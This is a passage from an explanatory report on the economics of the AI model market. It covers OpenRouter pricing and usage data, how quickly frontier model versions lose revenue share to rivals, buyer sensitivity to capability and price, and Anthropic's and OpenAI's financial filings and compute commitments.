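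These savings are hard to keep without repeated testing. He and colleagues measured the hosts again after 13 and 43 days. List prices had hardly moved, but the best choice had changed in several cases because a host had become unreliable, recovered or left the market.

Customers may also largely ignore small price differences. An earlier study of OpenRouter estimated that a host gained about 1.1% more use when it cut its price by 1%. Borri and colleagues, using more detailed data, found no clear response to price when they compared hosts of the same model on the same day. If they are right, a host gains little by undercutting its rivals, and prices can stay far apart even for identical weights.

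### Half the tokens and 15% of the money

Open-weight models have quickly gained share on OpenRouter. They handled about a third of its tokens by late 2025, according to *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens. Most of the growth came from Chinese models, whose weekly share rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. In Borri and colleagues' data, open-weight models had 48.4% of tokens by mid-April 2026 but only 15.3% of spending.

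People who doubt the commodity argument stress the second number. Borri and colleagues write that open models' share of tokens overstates their economic weight about threefold. Customers still paid about five times as much per token for closed models as for open ones, although they could easily switch.

The same figures are also consistent with Grogan's argument. A substitute sold near cost will always account for a small share of spending, however much it limits other prices. If the open-weight tokens in April had sold at the closed models' average price, total spending would have been 64% higher. That is an upper limit on the sales that closed models lost. The true figure is probably far lower, since much of this use exists only because it is cheap.

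Open-weight models had 15% of spending in April. In October, by Nicolas's figures, they had 28% of spending and about 70% of tokens. The two sources may classify some models differently, but if the spending share did nearly double in six months, that would mean open models had begun to take higher-paying work as well as cheap, high-volume work. Closed models still cost about six times as much per token as open ones in October.

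Measures of market concentration are also mixed. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that it fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. That is equivalent to a change from about two equal sellers to about five. These market shares are estimates, however, and Borri and colleagues find conflicting trends on OpenRouter. Between January 2024 and April 2026, concentration among developers there fell 26% measured in tokens but rose 72% measured in dollars, from 1,996 to 3,436. In dollars, the market went from the equivalent of five equal sellers to about three, while open-weight models were processing nearly half of the text.

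## How long does a better model keep its customers?

Frontier models usually lose most of their share of customers' spending within months, even though the models don't get worse. The companies that make them can keep their share for much longer by releasing new models. The best evidence on both points comes from Zhang and colleagues, who followed individual model versions on OpenRouter for more than two and a half years.

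### Half the share gone in twelve weeks

A model version is a fixed set of trained weights sold under one name. It doesn't change after release, so if it loses business, the main cause is probably the alternatives available to buyers. To measure the loss, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt weekly sales figures from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's rankings and from its more recent data feed. The figures cover 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They estimated each version's revenue from its token volume and list price, then calculated its share of total revenue. They used shares because OpenRouter was growing so fast that a version's sales could rise every month while its share fell.

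They also needed a single scale of capability, because developers stop using old benchmarks once models master them. They built one with a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. Its unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models on sale differ in capability. The best available model improved by 1.03 standard deviations a year.

The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks and 96% in a year. These periods start four weeks after launch, because customers take a few weeks to adopt a new model. A version counts as "frontier" here if it ranked in the top tenth for capability when it came out. Under other definitions, losing half took ten to fourteen weeks.

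A model can lose most of its share without its sales collapsing. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version that kept a twelfth of its share would earn as much as before. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median one earned only 8% less than it had four weeks after launch. But that figure leaves out versions withdrawn during the year. The 28 had lost 91% of their share, and a version that lost 96% would have earned about half as much as before. OpenRouter also grew faster than the model companies did. If spending on it had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

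A company therefore has little time to earn back what it spent on a version. At a gross margin of 60%, a version that cost $1 billion to develop would have to reach sales of $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion a year within about a month of launch to recover that cost. OpenAI's entire revenue was running at about $10 billion a year in mid-2025. Companies can accept having so little time because they reuse much of the work in later models.

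OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral also keep selling old versions long after most customers have left. They typically withdraw a version 16 months after its release. They announce the withdrawal date after about 11 months, when the version has already earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter.

### Who takes the lost share

To find out where the lost share went, Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline versions that were at least 26 weeks old and still sold at the same price. These versions had not changed, so if they lost share as a group, the alternatives must have become more attractive. By this method, 84% of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year went to newer models from rival companies, and 14% went to newer models from the same company. Price changes to older models accounted for almost none of the loss.

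The 84% is a rough estimate. It comes from only 28 model versions, and its margin of error runs from 63% to 112%. The figure can exceed 100% because a version may become more attractive in some ways while rivals take share from it. If the fixed point includes only versions at least a year old, the figure drops to 53%. If customers move more readily between models from the same company, that company's own new models account for about a third of the loss. Rivals account for more of the loss than the company's own new models in every variant of the calculation.

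A model's loss of revenue share is much harder to attribute to any particular release. Four leading models each faced between 48 and 74 comparable or better rival releases during their lifetimes, more than one every two weeks. A model's revenue share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after such a release, and by about 21% in the rare periods without one. Models lose customers to a steady stream of competitors, so a delay by one rival does little to slow the loss.

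Using data on 277 applications, Zhang and colleagues found that older models lost usage because applications replaced them with newer ones, not because the applications themselves lost popularity. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within about a week of reaching OpenRouter.

### What happened to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of revenue on OpenRouter. Anthropic released its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in late February, and within four weeks the older model had lost three quarters of its share, even though its price stayed the same.

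Most of those customers stayed with Anthropic. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked daily use for about twenty days before and after the launch. Use of the old model fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The same pattern appeared when Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet, although many customers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, perhaps because it suited some tasks better.

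GPT-4o had a more typical decline. Its revenue share rose to 18%, then fell in steps as rivals released new models. A year after launch, it was below 1%.

Anthropic's position was much more stable than that of any of its models. It had the highest revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks that Zhang and colleagues rank. It needed a steady supply of new models to keep that lead. Anthropic released eight of the 30 frontier versions that came out in that period, and its median release came a week after a rival's. Its lead was less secure by tokens processed, since Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first on OpenRouter by that measure at some point in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues.

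### A rule for how fast a model falls behind

Zhang and colleagues derive a simple rule for the speed of the decline. If prices stay the same and rivals keep up with the frontier, a version loses share at the rate

θ × (1 − s) × g

θ (theta) is how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the version's own market share and g is how much rivals improve in a year. They estimate θ at 2.74. A typical frontier version has a share of 1.6%, and g is 1.03, so the rate is 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78 a year. This is a continuous rate, like compound interest in reverse. After one year the version keeps e^−2.78 of its share, or about 6%. The rate they measured directly was 2.56, which would leave about 8%.

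If two models cost the same and are otherwise alike, the same θ of 2.74 implies that a lead of 0.25 standard deviations nearly doubles the better one's odds of being chosen, since e^(2.74 × 0.25) ≈ 1.98. A rival that improves at the usual 1.03 standard deviations a year closes that gap in about 13 weeks if the better model doesn't improve.

| Lead over a rival, in standard deviations | Odds that a buyer picks the better model | Weeks until the rival catches up |
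|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 to 1 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 25 |
| 1 | 15 to 1 | 50 |

If the rival keeps improving after it has caught up, buyers will prefer it two to one another 13 weeks later.

The rule also applies to a whole company. If a company with 27% of the market stopped releasing models, its share would shrink at a rate of 2.07 a year, so it would lose about 87% of that share in twelve months. If every company with closed models stopped at once, each would still lose about 41% of its share in a year to open-weight models that kept improving.

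The main doubt about the 2.74 estimate is that it comes from comparing different models. More capable models may also be more reliable or better at using software tools, so the estimate could count customers who came for those reasons as drawn by capability. Measuring capability in other ways gave figures from about 2.0 to 3.1.

Buyers also seem to have become less sensitive to capability, with the estimate falling from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that most traffic now goes to a few leading models that differ little from one another. If so, that would partly support Evans's view that frontier models are converging, although at 2.56 buyers still respond strongly to capability.

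### Programmers leave first

OpenRouter sorts part of its traffic by purpose, so the decline can be measured for each kind of work. These figures are shares of tokens, not of revenue.

| Use | Share of sorted tokens | Weeks for a frontier version to lose half its share | Sensitivity to capability (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 | 3.0 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 | 2.1 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 | 2.2 |
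| Role-play | 10% | 29 | 2.2 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 | 0.5 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline | 1.8 |

Programmers have good reason to switch models. A coding agent fails when its model fails, so a slightly better model can finish jobs that the old one could not. Programming dominates OpenRouter's sorted traffic, so the overall rate of decline is close to the rate for programmers. A model company that sold mainly to other customers would probably keep them longer.

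The rule predicts the average rate across twelve uses well, but it fails for translation. It predicts that a frontier version will lose half its translation share in about 22 weeks, but the data show no loss. Translation services adopt new models slowly, so a version may still be gaining customers for most of its first year. Models more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens in 2026, compared with 0.2% in programming.

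Loyal customers are not always valuable. In late 2025, translation customers on OpenRouter paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens, according to Demirer and colleagues, and used some of the least capable models. Customers who used models for search engine optimisation, which helps websites rank higher in search results, paid $1.40, the most of any group. A frontier version took about 25 weeks to lose half its share of their work, but they accounted for only 0.3% of sorted tokens.

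### Buyers respond more to quality than to price

A lead of 0.25 standard deviations, about 13 weeks of progress, doubles a model's odds of being chosen. To get the same effect from a discount, a seller would have to cut its price by 63% if price sensitivity matches the lowest estimate from Zhang and colleagues (0.69), or by 29% if it matches the highest (about 2).

In a commodity market such as copper, a producer that charged 2% less than the others could sell everything it had. Buyers on OpenRouter abandon a model within months, but mostly for a better one. A company that has fallen behind will therefore struggle to win them back with a modest discount, and a company in front has little reason to offer one. This helps explain why developers rarely change the price of an existing model and spend heavily on the next one.

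The weak response to price is the less certain half of this comparison. A seller that lost only 0.7% of its usage when it raised its price 1% would earn more revenue and need fewer servers, so it should keep raising the price. Model companies may be holding prices down to win customers, but more likely the 0.69 estimate is too low. Expensive models probably have advantages that benchmarks miss, and buyers who pay for those advantages seem less sensitive to price than they are.

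Demirer and colleagues show how large this distortion can be. Across all the open-weight models in their data, a 1% lower price was associated with only 0.55% more use. The figure doubled to about 1.1% when they compared hosts of the same model.

| Estimate | What it compares | Extra use from a 1% lower price | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models in the same week | 0.7% | Dearer models may be better in ways that benchmarks miss |
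| Zhang and colleagues | Closed models before and after a price change | 0.9% (range 0.4% to 1.5%) | There were few changes, and use was already shifting before them |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model | 1.1% | OpenRouter's software often picks the host, partly on price |

The 1.1% figure measures only how customers move between sellers of the same model, so it is of little use for judging competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. It also overstates how much total use would grow if every host cut its price, because much of the gain at a cheaper host comes from more expensive ones. And it measures responses from one day to the next, while companies may take months to plan new uses for cheaper models.

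*State of AI*, the study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, compares the average cost of each kind of work with how much of it customers do. Work on technology costs far more per token than any other kind, yet customers do a lot of it. That work may be worth more to them, so their heavy use doesn't show that they ignore price. The study doesn't measure how they would react if the price changed.

None of these estimates comes from an experiment in which a seller changed prices at random. Together they suggest that price matters more than the lowest estimate implies, but far less than it would if the products were interchangeable.

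### Using several suppliers at once

Customers can leave quickly if they already use another model. The average OpenRouter account uses more than five models, according to Borri and colleagues, but OpenRouter attracts people who want a choice. Demirer and colleagues studied business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that the share using more than one model in a given month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025. Most of those companies still sent more than 90% of their work to one model, which suggests they were trying out the others.

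The Azure figures can't show how companies divide work between OpenAI and its closest rivals. At the time, Azure sold no widely used models except OpenAI's, so a company using two models often got both from OpenAI. Even a company that tries a second supplier on just 5% of its work has already done some of the testing it would need to move the rest, and it can use that to bargain for a lower price.

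Routing software, which chooses where to send each of an application's requests, makes switching models even easier. OpenRouter can send a request to the cheapest or fastest host of a given model, or to a second model when the first is unavailable. Borri and colleagues think the cost of a token used by AI agents has fallen partly because companies struggling with growing bills are routing requests to cheaper models.

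There is no sign yet that routing makes frontier models lose customers faster. Zhang and colleagues looked at eight gateways, services that pass requests to models on behalf of other applications. Frontier versions lost about 4% of their share each week on the gateways, compared with about 5% in coding tools. New versions took seven weeks to reach their peak on the gateways, compared with three in coding tools. Eight gateways is a small sample, but the results suggest that the ability to switch matters less than how much a customer gains from a better model.

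### What makes customers stay

Changing a model takes one line of code on OpenRouter, but a careful customer also has to test the new model on its own work, rewrite instructions that suited the old one and check that its other software still works. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of customers' eventual shift to a better alternative happens in about five and a half weeks. Large users recover the cost of switching soonest because the savings or improvements apply to more requests, while a small user may never recover it.

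Some customers stay much longer. *State of AI* found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later. The same was true of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro that June. Later groups left sooner. The study calls this the "glass slipper" effect. Its explanation is that early customers build their systems around the first model that does some job well. Customers who arrive later can choose among several such models, so they have less reason to commit to one.

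This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The 40% figure describes two of the most loyal groups, and even they lost 60% of their customers within five months. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had no such group. The study counts anyone who comes back as retained, even if they have moved most of their work elsewhere. Early users may also be more committed for other reasons.

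It matters to a model company whether customers are loyal to a single version or to the company. Zhang and colleagues tested whether customers who replace a model prefer another from the same company. They found a modest preference, estimated at 0.21 (range 0.03 to 0.39) on a scale where 0 means no preference and values near 1 mean a very strong one. They couldn't confirm this preference within individual applications.

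Stored information may make customers less likely to change supplier. An agent that switches in the middle of a long task loses the discount on cached text, because the new supplier has to process the text again, but this matters only until the task ends. A chatbot's memory of a person's work and preferences could keep that person as a customer for years, unless they can transfer it to another chatbot. OpenRouter's data can't be used to measure this effect, because they exclude people who use ChatGPT and similar products directly.

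Contracts seem to offer less protection than these companies' size might suggest. Many of Anthropic's large customers reportedly have no long-term contract, according to Peterson, although Anthropic has committed itself to its own infrastructure suppliers for about a decade. To tie customers in by other means, it has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to help customers build AI into their operations. A customer that has redesigned its work around Claude would find it costly to leave, though much of that redesign might also work with another company's model.

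Customers who stay can become much more valuable. OpenAI reports that companies already using ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it by March 2026. That figure covers subscriptions, not use billed by the token, so it doesn't show how their spending changed.

### Could one company's lead become permanent?

The strongest objection to this argument is that a model company's main asset is its ability to make the next model. The company's data, training methods, computer systems and staff carry over when a version becomes obsolete.

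To test how long that advantage lasts, Zhang and colleagues identified 47 occasions when a developer's own release clearly improved its position relative to the five leading developers. The average gain was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the release, 0.33 six months later and 0.20 after a year. Such a lead takes roughly 12 to 17 months to halve, depending on the method, while the revenue share of a single version halves in 12 weeks. The extra revenue that came with the lead did not measurably decline within a year.

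So a laboratory's know-how outlasts its models, as Nicolas argues, but rivals erode that advantage too. In the main test, the halving time could be anywhere from about six months to four years, and the revenue figures are even less precise.

A lead might last longer if it brought in enough money to pay for the next one. By the same estimates, a company with 27% of the market would rise to 46% if it pulled 0.3 standard deviations ahead of equal rivals, and drop to 14% if it fell 0.3 behind. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a company that far behind almost stopped investing, while the leader kept pace with the frontier. But when they simulated two companies that release models one at a time, the lead changed hands at least twice a year wherever the simulation settled into a stable pattern. The second simulation is closer to how companies actually compete, and it better fits the frequent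 changes at the top of capability rankings.

AI that does AI research could change this. A company with the best model could use it to write code, run experiments and improve the next model, which would then do the same work better. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Peterson says investors in OpenAI and Anthropic may have had it in mind, but public documents don't show whether they did.

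For a lead to become permanent, the leader has to improve faster than its rivals, so it isn't enough for everyone to speed up. In the 47 cases above, the average lead shrank by 0.31 standard deviations in a year, or about 30% of a normal year's progress at the frontier. On that rough measure, AI would have to speed up the leader's progress by about 30% more than its rivals' just to preserve the lead.

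Competitors can also use AI for research, including any model sold to the public. A company gains an advantage only from a model it keeps to itself or from having more computing power to run models.

On the scale used by Zhang and colleagues, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one fell from 0.76 standard deviations in early 2024 to 0.39 in spring 2026, or from about nine months of frontier progress to four and a half. If AI research were already giving the leaders a lasting advantage, this gap should be growing.

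## Do the companies that train frontier models make money?

A model company has to keep releasing better models to hold its customers, so each model has to help pay for the next. The most detailed evidence on whether models do this comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. Anthropic published the first version of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added its third-quarter accounts in an amendment on 2 November.

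Anthropic is close to breaking even on its operations. It lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (Gavin, 2026). That is a loss of about 4 cents per dollar of revenue, down from more than $1.70 in 2025.

### Anthropic's results by quarter

The revenue and operating results below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Several of the other figures are calculated by subtraction from half-year totals in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026).

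| 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing costs | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Net loss | −14.4 | −66.3 | −23.3 |

Anthropic tracks its revenue per dollar spent on computing. The figure was below 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025, reached $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and fell to $1.72 in the third. The $1.72 follows from the 42% "compute gross margin" in AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investment blog's summary of the amended filing. A 42% margin means that computing took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue.

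Anthropic blames the fall mainly on $5.0 billion of computing it bought under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. If the ratio had stayed at $2.08, the quarter's computing would have cost about $1.7 billion less. Anthropic had not fixed enough of its costs in advance, so its suppliers took part of the gain from the shortage of computing power.

Price cuts explain less of the fall. Contract discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). With that revenue, Anthropic would have taken in $1.79 per dollar spent on computing, so the cuts account for about a sixth of the drop. Even that share is probably too high, because customers would have used fewer tokens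 at the old prices. But OpenAI's September price cuts came too late to affect the quarter much.

Anthropic's adjusted results exclude pay in shares and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. On that basis, its profit was 15% of revenue in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. The donation charge is unusual, and excluding it alone would turn the $567 million operating loss into a profit of about $1.4 billion. Excluding pay in shares is harder to justify. Such pay uses no cash, but it reduces other shareholders' stakes in the company, and Anthropic will presumably keep paying it.

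### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, more than three times its revenue. Most of the loss comes from how accountants treat convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that can convert into 1% of its shares, when the company is worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion. The company must then record a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no money and its business may be doing better than ever. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, since they give up shares worth $3 billion for a loan of $1 billion.

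In the third quarter, changes in the value of such notes and similar instruments made up $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). An accounting charge also made up $34 billion of the $42 billion net loss in 2025, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026).

Cash gives a better picture of the business. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and it spent $482 million on long-lived assets, which left about $3.45 billion. That spending was low because Anthropic rented nearly all its computing. Tully reports that Anthropic now plans to buy the chips for some data centres itself, and that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. The first half is therefore a poor guide to how much cash Anthropic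 will have left in future.

### What the computing bill shows about gross margins

Revenue per dollar of computing differs from gross margin, which counts only the direct costs of serving customers. Besides serving customers, Anthropic's computing supports research, the training of new models and its own staff's use of Claude, all of which gross margin excludes. Gross margin also includes some direct costs other than computing, such as customer support.

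Evans estimated in July that the margin on inference was 40–50%. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private businesses, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter was about 44%.

The accounts suggest that both estimates are too low for that quarter. At a 44% margin, serving customers would have cost Anthropic $6.5 billion, but its whole computing bill, including training, was $5.6 billion. A 44% margin would therefore require at least $0.9 billion of other direct costs, and more once training is excluded. The 65–85% margin that Nicolas reports from analysts who had read the prospectus fits the accounts better. The lower range may still have been right for earlier periods or other companies.

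### Is training a one-off cost?

A company can make money on every model and still lose money every year. Suppose it spends $1 billion training a model that earns $2 billion after running costs the following year and is then obsolete. Each new model costs three times as much to train as the last and earns proportionally more, until the company stops raising its training budget in year 4.

| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent on training the next | Company's profit or loss |
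|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $9 billion | −$3 billion |
| 4 | $18 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |

Each model in this table earns back twice what it cost, but the company still loses money for three years. People disagree about what happens in year 4. Optimists expect the company to level off its spending and collect the profit. But if rivals keep raising their budgets, the company's next model will be worse than theirs and will earn less than the table shows.

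If the company stopped training new models, it would make $18 billion in year 4 but very little in year 5, because the median frontier version loses 96% of its revenue share in a year. Training is therefore a permanent cost, and it is unclear how fast that cost has to grow.

American accounting rules generally require a company to count research and development as an expense when it spends the money. Anthropic's results therefore already treat most training as a running cost, whereas a company that builds a factory can spread the cost over many years. If half of Anthropic's computing bill went on training and research, and computing were its only direct cost, its third-quarter gross margin would be about 71%, which is within the analysts' range.

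| Treatment of training | Training cost charged to the third quarter | Adjusted operating profit | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost, charged at once | $4.9 billion | $2.5 billion | 15% |
| Investment, spread over four quarters | $2.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 27% |
| One-off cost, left out | 0 | $7.4 billion | 44% |

The middle row shows a lower cost than the top row only because spending is growing. If Anthropic spent the same amount on training every quarter, both treatments would give the same profit. A year is a reasonable period to spread the training cost over, since a model version earns most of its revenue within a year and the know-how behind it lasts somewhat longer.

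The bottom row shows what Anthropic might earn if it never had to train another model, but nothing in its plans suggests it will stop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. As long as competitors keep training models, the top row is the right one for an investor who wants to know how much money the business can pay out.

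### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI's latest full-year accounts are much worse than Anthropic's recent ones, but they cover 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the journalist Ed Zitron made them public and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, almost two thirds of which came from outside its operations.

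In 2025, close to half of OpenAI's costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. These payments came to roughly $16 billion or $17 billion, more than OpenAI received from all its customers.

Anthropic's losses in 2025 were as large as OpenAI's relative to revenue, and it nearly eliminated them within nine months. OpenAI could do the same, but it also has to pay for ChatGPT's many free users, and it has cut its prices sharply since July. Investors may have to wait for the details, because OpenAI's own IPO filing is confidential and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the IPO in 2027.

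### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are far larger than its losses. Press reports give very different totals because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | The part of seven large contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel | Tully |
| $518 billion | Computing commitments in a leaked draft, September | Dina |
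| $630 billion | All seven contracts in the October prospectus | Tully |
| About $800 billion | Commentators' total for the October prospectus | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after 30 September | EconoTimes |

The last total, from the November amendment, is the most complete. It covers the period to 2045, and nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Anthropic could end up paying less or more than this. About $213.8 billion of the total is under agreements that either include a right to terminate or depend on conditions that haven't yet been met, such as a supplier finding the money to build. Without those agreements, the total is $681.6 billion. Beyond the total, Anthropic expects to pay $150–175 billion under contracts that don't fix a dollar amount.

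Anthropic has to pay $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030, or about $105 billion a year if spread evenly. To take in $1.72 for each of those dollars, as in the third quarter, it needs yearly revenue of about $180 billion. That is about 2.7 times its third-quarter revenue, which was equal to $68 billion a year.

The payments rise over time. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the first twelve months, which would require $120 billion of revenue at the same ratio. The remaining $377.7 billion averages $116 billion a year, which would require $200 billion of annual revenue.

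Whether that is a lot depends on how fast growth slows. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, and at that pace Anthropic would reach $180 billion a year in less than eight months. At 10% a quarter, it would take more than two and a half years. The prospectus doesn't promise any growth: "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

Anthropic could also survive on less than $180 billion in revenue, because its other costs need not grow as fast as its computing costs. In the third quarter, those other costs ran at about $23 billion a year, excluding the donation charge. If they stayed there, Anthropic would break even on revenue of $128 billion, assuming it needs no computing beyond what it has already agreed to buy.

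A harsher test assumes that revenue stops growing. With $68 billion coming in and $128 billion going out each year, Anthropic would lose $60 billion a year, or about $256 billion by the end of 2030. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised about $117.6 billion before fees by selling shares in November (Anthropic, 2026). So it could just about pay its bills until 2031, but it would have almost nothing left for the other $448 billion.

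### How this differs from a carrier's debt

Anthropic's spending commitments are about 13 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Many of the payments are fixed regardless of its sales, like the interest on a fibre carrier's debt. Some of its contracts are "take-or-pay", so it pays for capacity whether or not it uses it.

But carriers paid interest on networks they had already built, whereas Anthropic's payments are for computing it has yet to receive. If demand is strong, that computing brings in revenue. If Anthropic has more than it needs, it may be able to pass some on to another company, but it would most want to do so during a general surplus, when it would get a poor price. Anthropic also raised much of its money by selling shares, and shareholders, unlike Global Crossing's lenders, can't force a company into bankruptcy by demanding their money back.

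The greatest similarity to telecoms is the danger of being tied to old prices, as fibre carriers were while they still owed their original debt. If computing becomes much cheaper by 2029, Anthropic could still be paying 2026 prices while a new rival rents the same capacity for far less. Anthropic wants long contracts now because they protect it while computing is scarce, but they become a burden if the shortage ends.

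When a telecoms carrier went bankrupt, its network went to whoever bought it. Anthropic rents most of its computing, so if it failed, its suppliers would keep the data centres, lose the payments they had counted on, and look for other tenants.

### How much depends on a few customers?

Fixed payments are more dangerous for a company that could lose a large part of its revenue at once. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came from customers who pay for what they use and can cut their spending without cancelling anything. Subscriptions brought in the rest, $6.9 billion.

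Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them had spent over $1 million, and about 250 had spent over $10 million.

These numbers show that Anthropic has many large customers, but they give little indication of how much it depends on the largest. Its revenue over those twelve months was about $35 billion. The top 250 customers must have contributed at least $2.5 billion of that, or 7%, but the published counts are also consistent with a share of more than 90%. A handful of software companies that resell Claude inside their own products could bring in more revenue than thousands of other customers.

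Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now spend around nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. This is strong evidence that buyers don't treat Claude as interchangeable with cheaper models. It is weaker evidence of loyalty, because businesses everywhere were using far more AI that year, and a customer can multiply its spending with Anthropic while also buying from OpenAI.

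### What investors paid in November

Investors were more confident than Anthropic's bankers had expected. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), an amendment to the prospectus dated 17 November, gave a likely price of $70 to $78 a share. The shares sold for $83, and the company offered more of them than it had planned. The public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

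Seven companies that make chips or sell computing power (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price. This resembles the vendor financing of the telecoms boom, except that Lucent lent its customers money they had to repay, while these companies bought shares and will lose money if the price falls. Their $26 billion is also only about 3% of what Anthropic has agreed to spend.

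Before the sale, Anthropic reportedly wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Even the lower figure is 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. A valuation like this reflects what investors expect, and they can be wrong. Investors also had high expectations for WorldCom in 2000, two years before it went bankrupt.

PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, and a gross margin of 40–50%, to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. That revenue is at least five times the company's third-quarter rate and about twice what it needs to keep up with its commitments.

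If the margin fell below 35%, the calculation would value the company at 70% to 81% less. In a separate estimate that Gavin quotes, Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook values Anthropic at $1.42 trillion. He would lower that to $1.27 trillion if the company spent more than $600 billion on computing before 2031 without the revenue to match. These estimates suggest that a price war would hurt shareholders more than heavy spending on computing would.

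## Do applications built on other companies' models keep their margins?

The telecoms comparison implies that if competition pushes down the profit of model companies, that profit will go to applications instead, just as WhatsApp and Apple prospered on networks other companies built. Coding is the best test of this because it was one of the first areas where businesses paid heavily for AI. So far the evidence is discouraging for independent application companies. Cursor, the best known of them, reached about $4 billion of annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year). It kept little or none of that after paying to serve its customers, and then sold itself to SpaceX, which trains its own models.

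### Why applications could come out ahead

An application company deals directly with its customers. Its product connects to their files and other software, and their staff build habits around it. The company can also switch models without staff having to learn anything new. Evans thinks chatbots are a poor interface for most work, which would leave room for other companies to build better interfaces.

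Customers increasingly want a choice of models. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) reports that the share of large companies using three or more model families has risen from 68% to 81%. Messer, an entrepreneur with a commercial interest in the subject, advises companies to rent models but own the software around them, often called the harness. An independent application can offer a choice of models more credibly than a model company, which has a reason to favour its own.

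### What is left after paying for tokens

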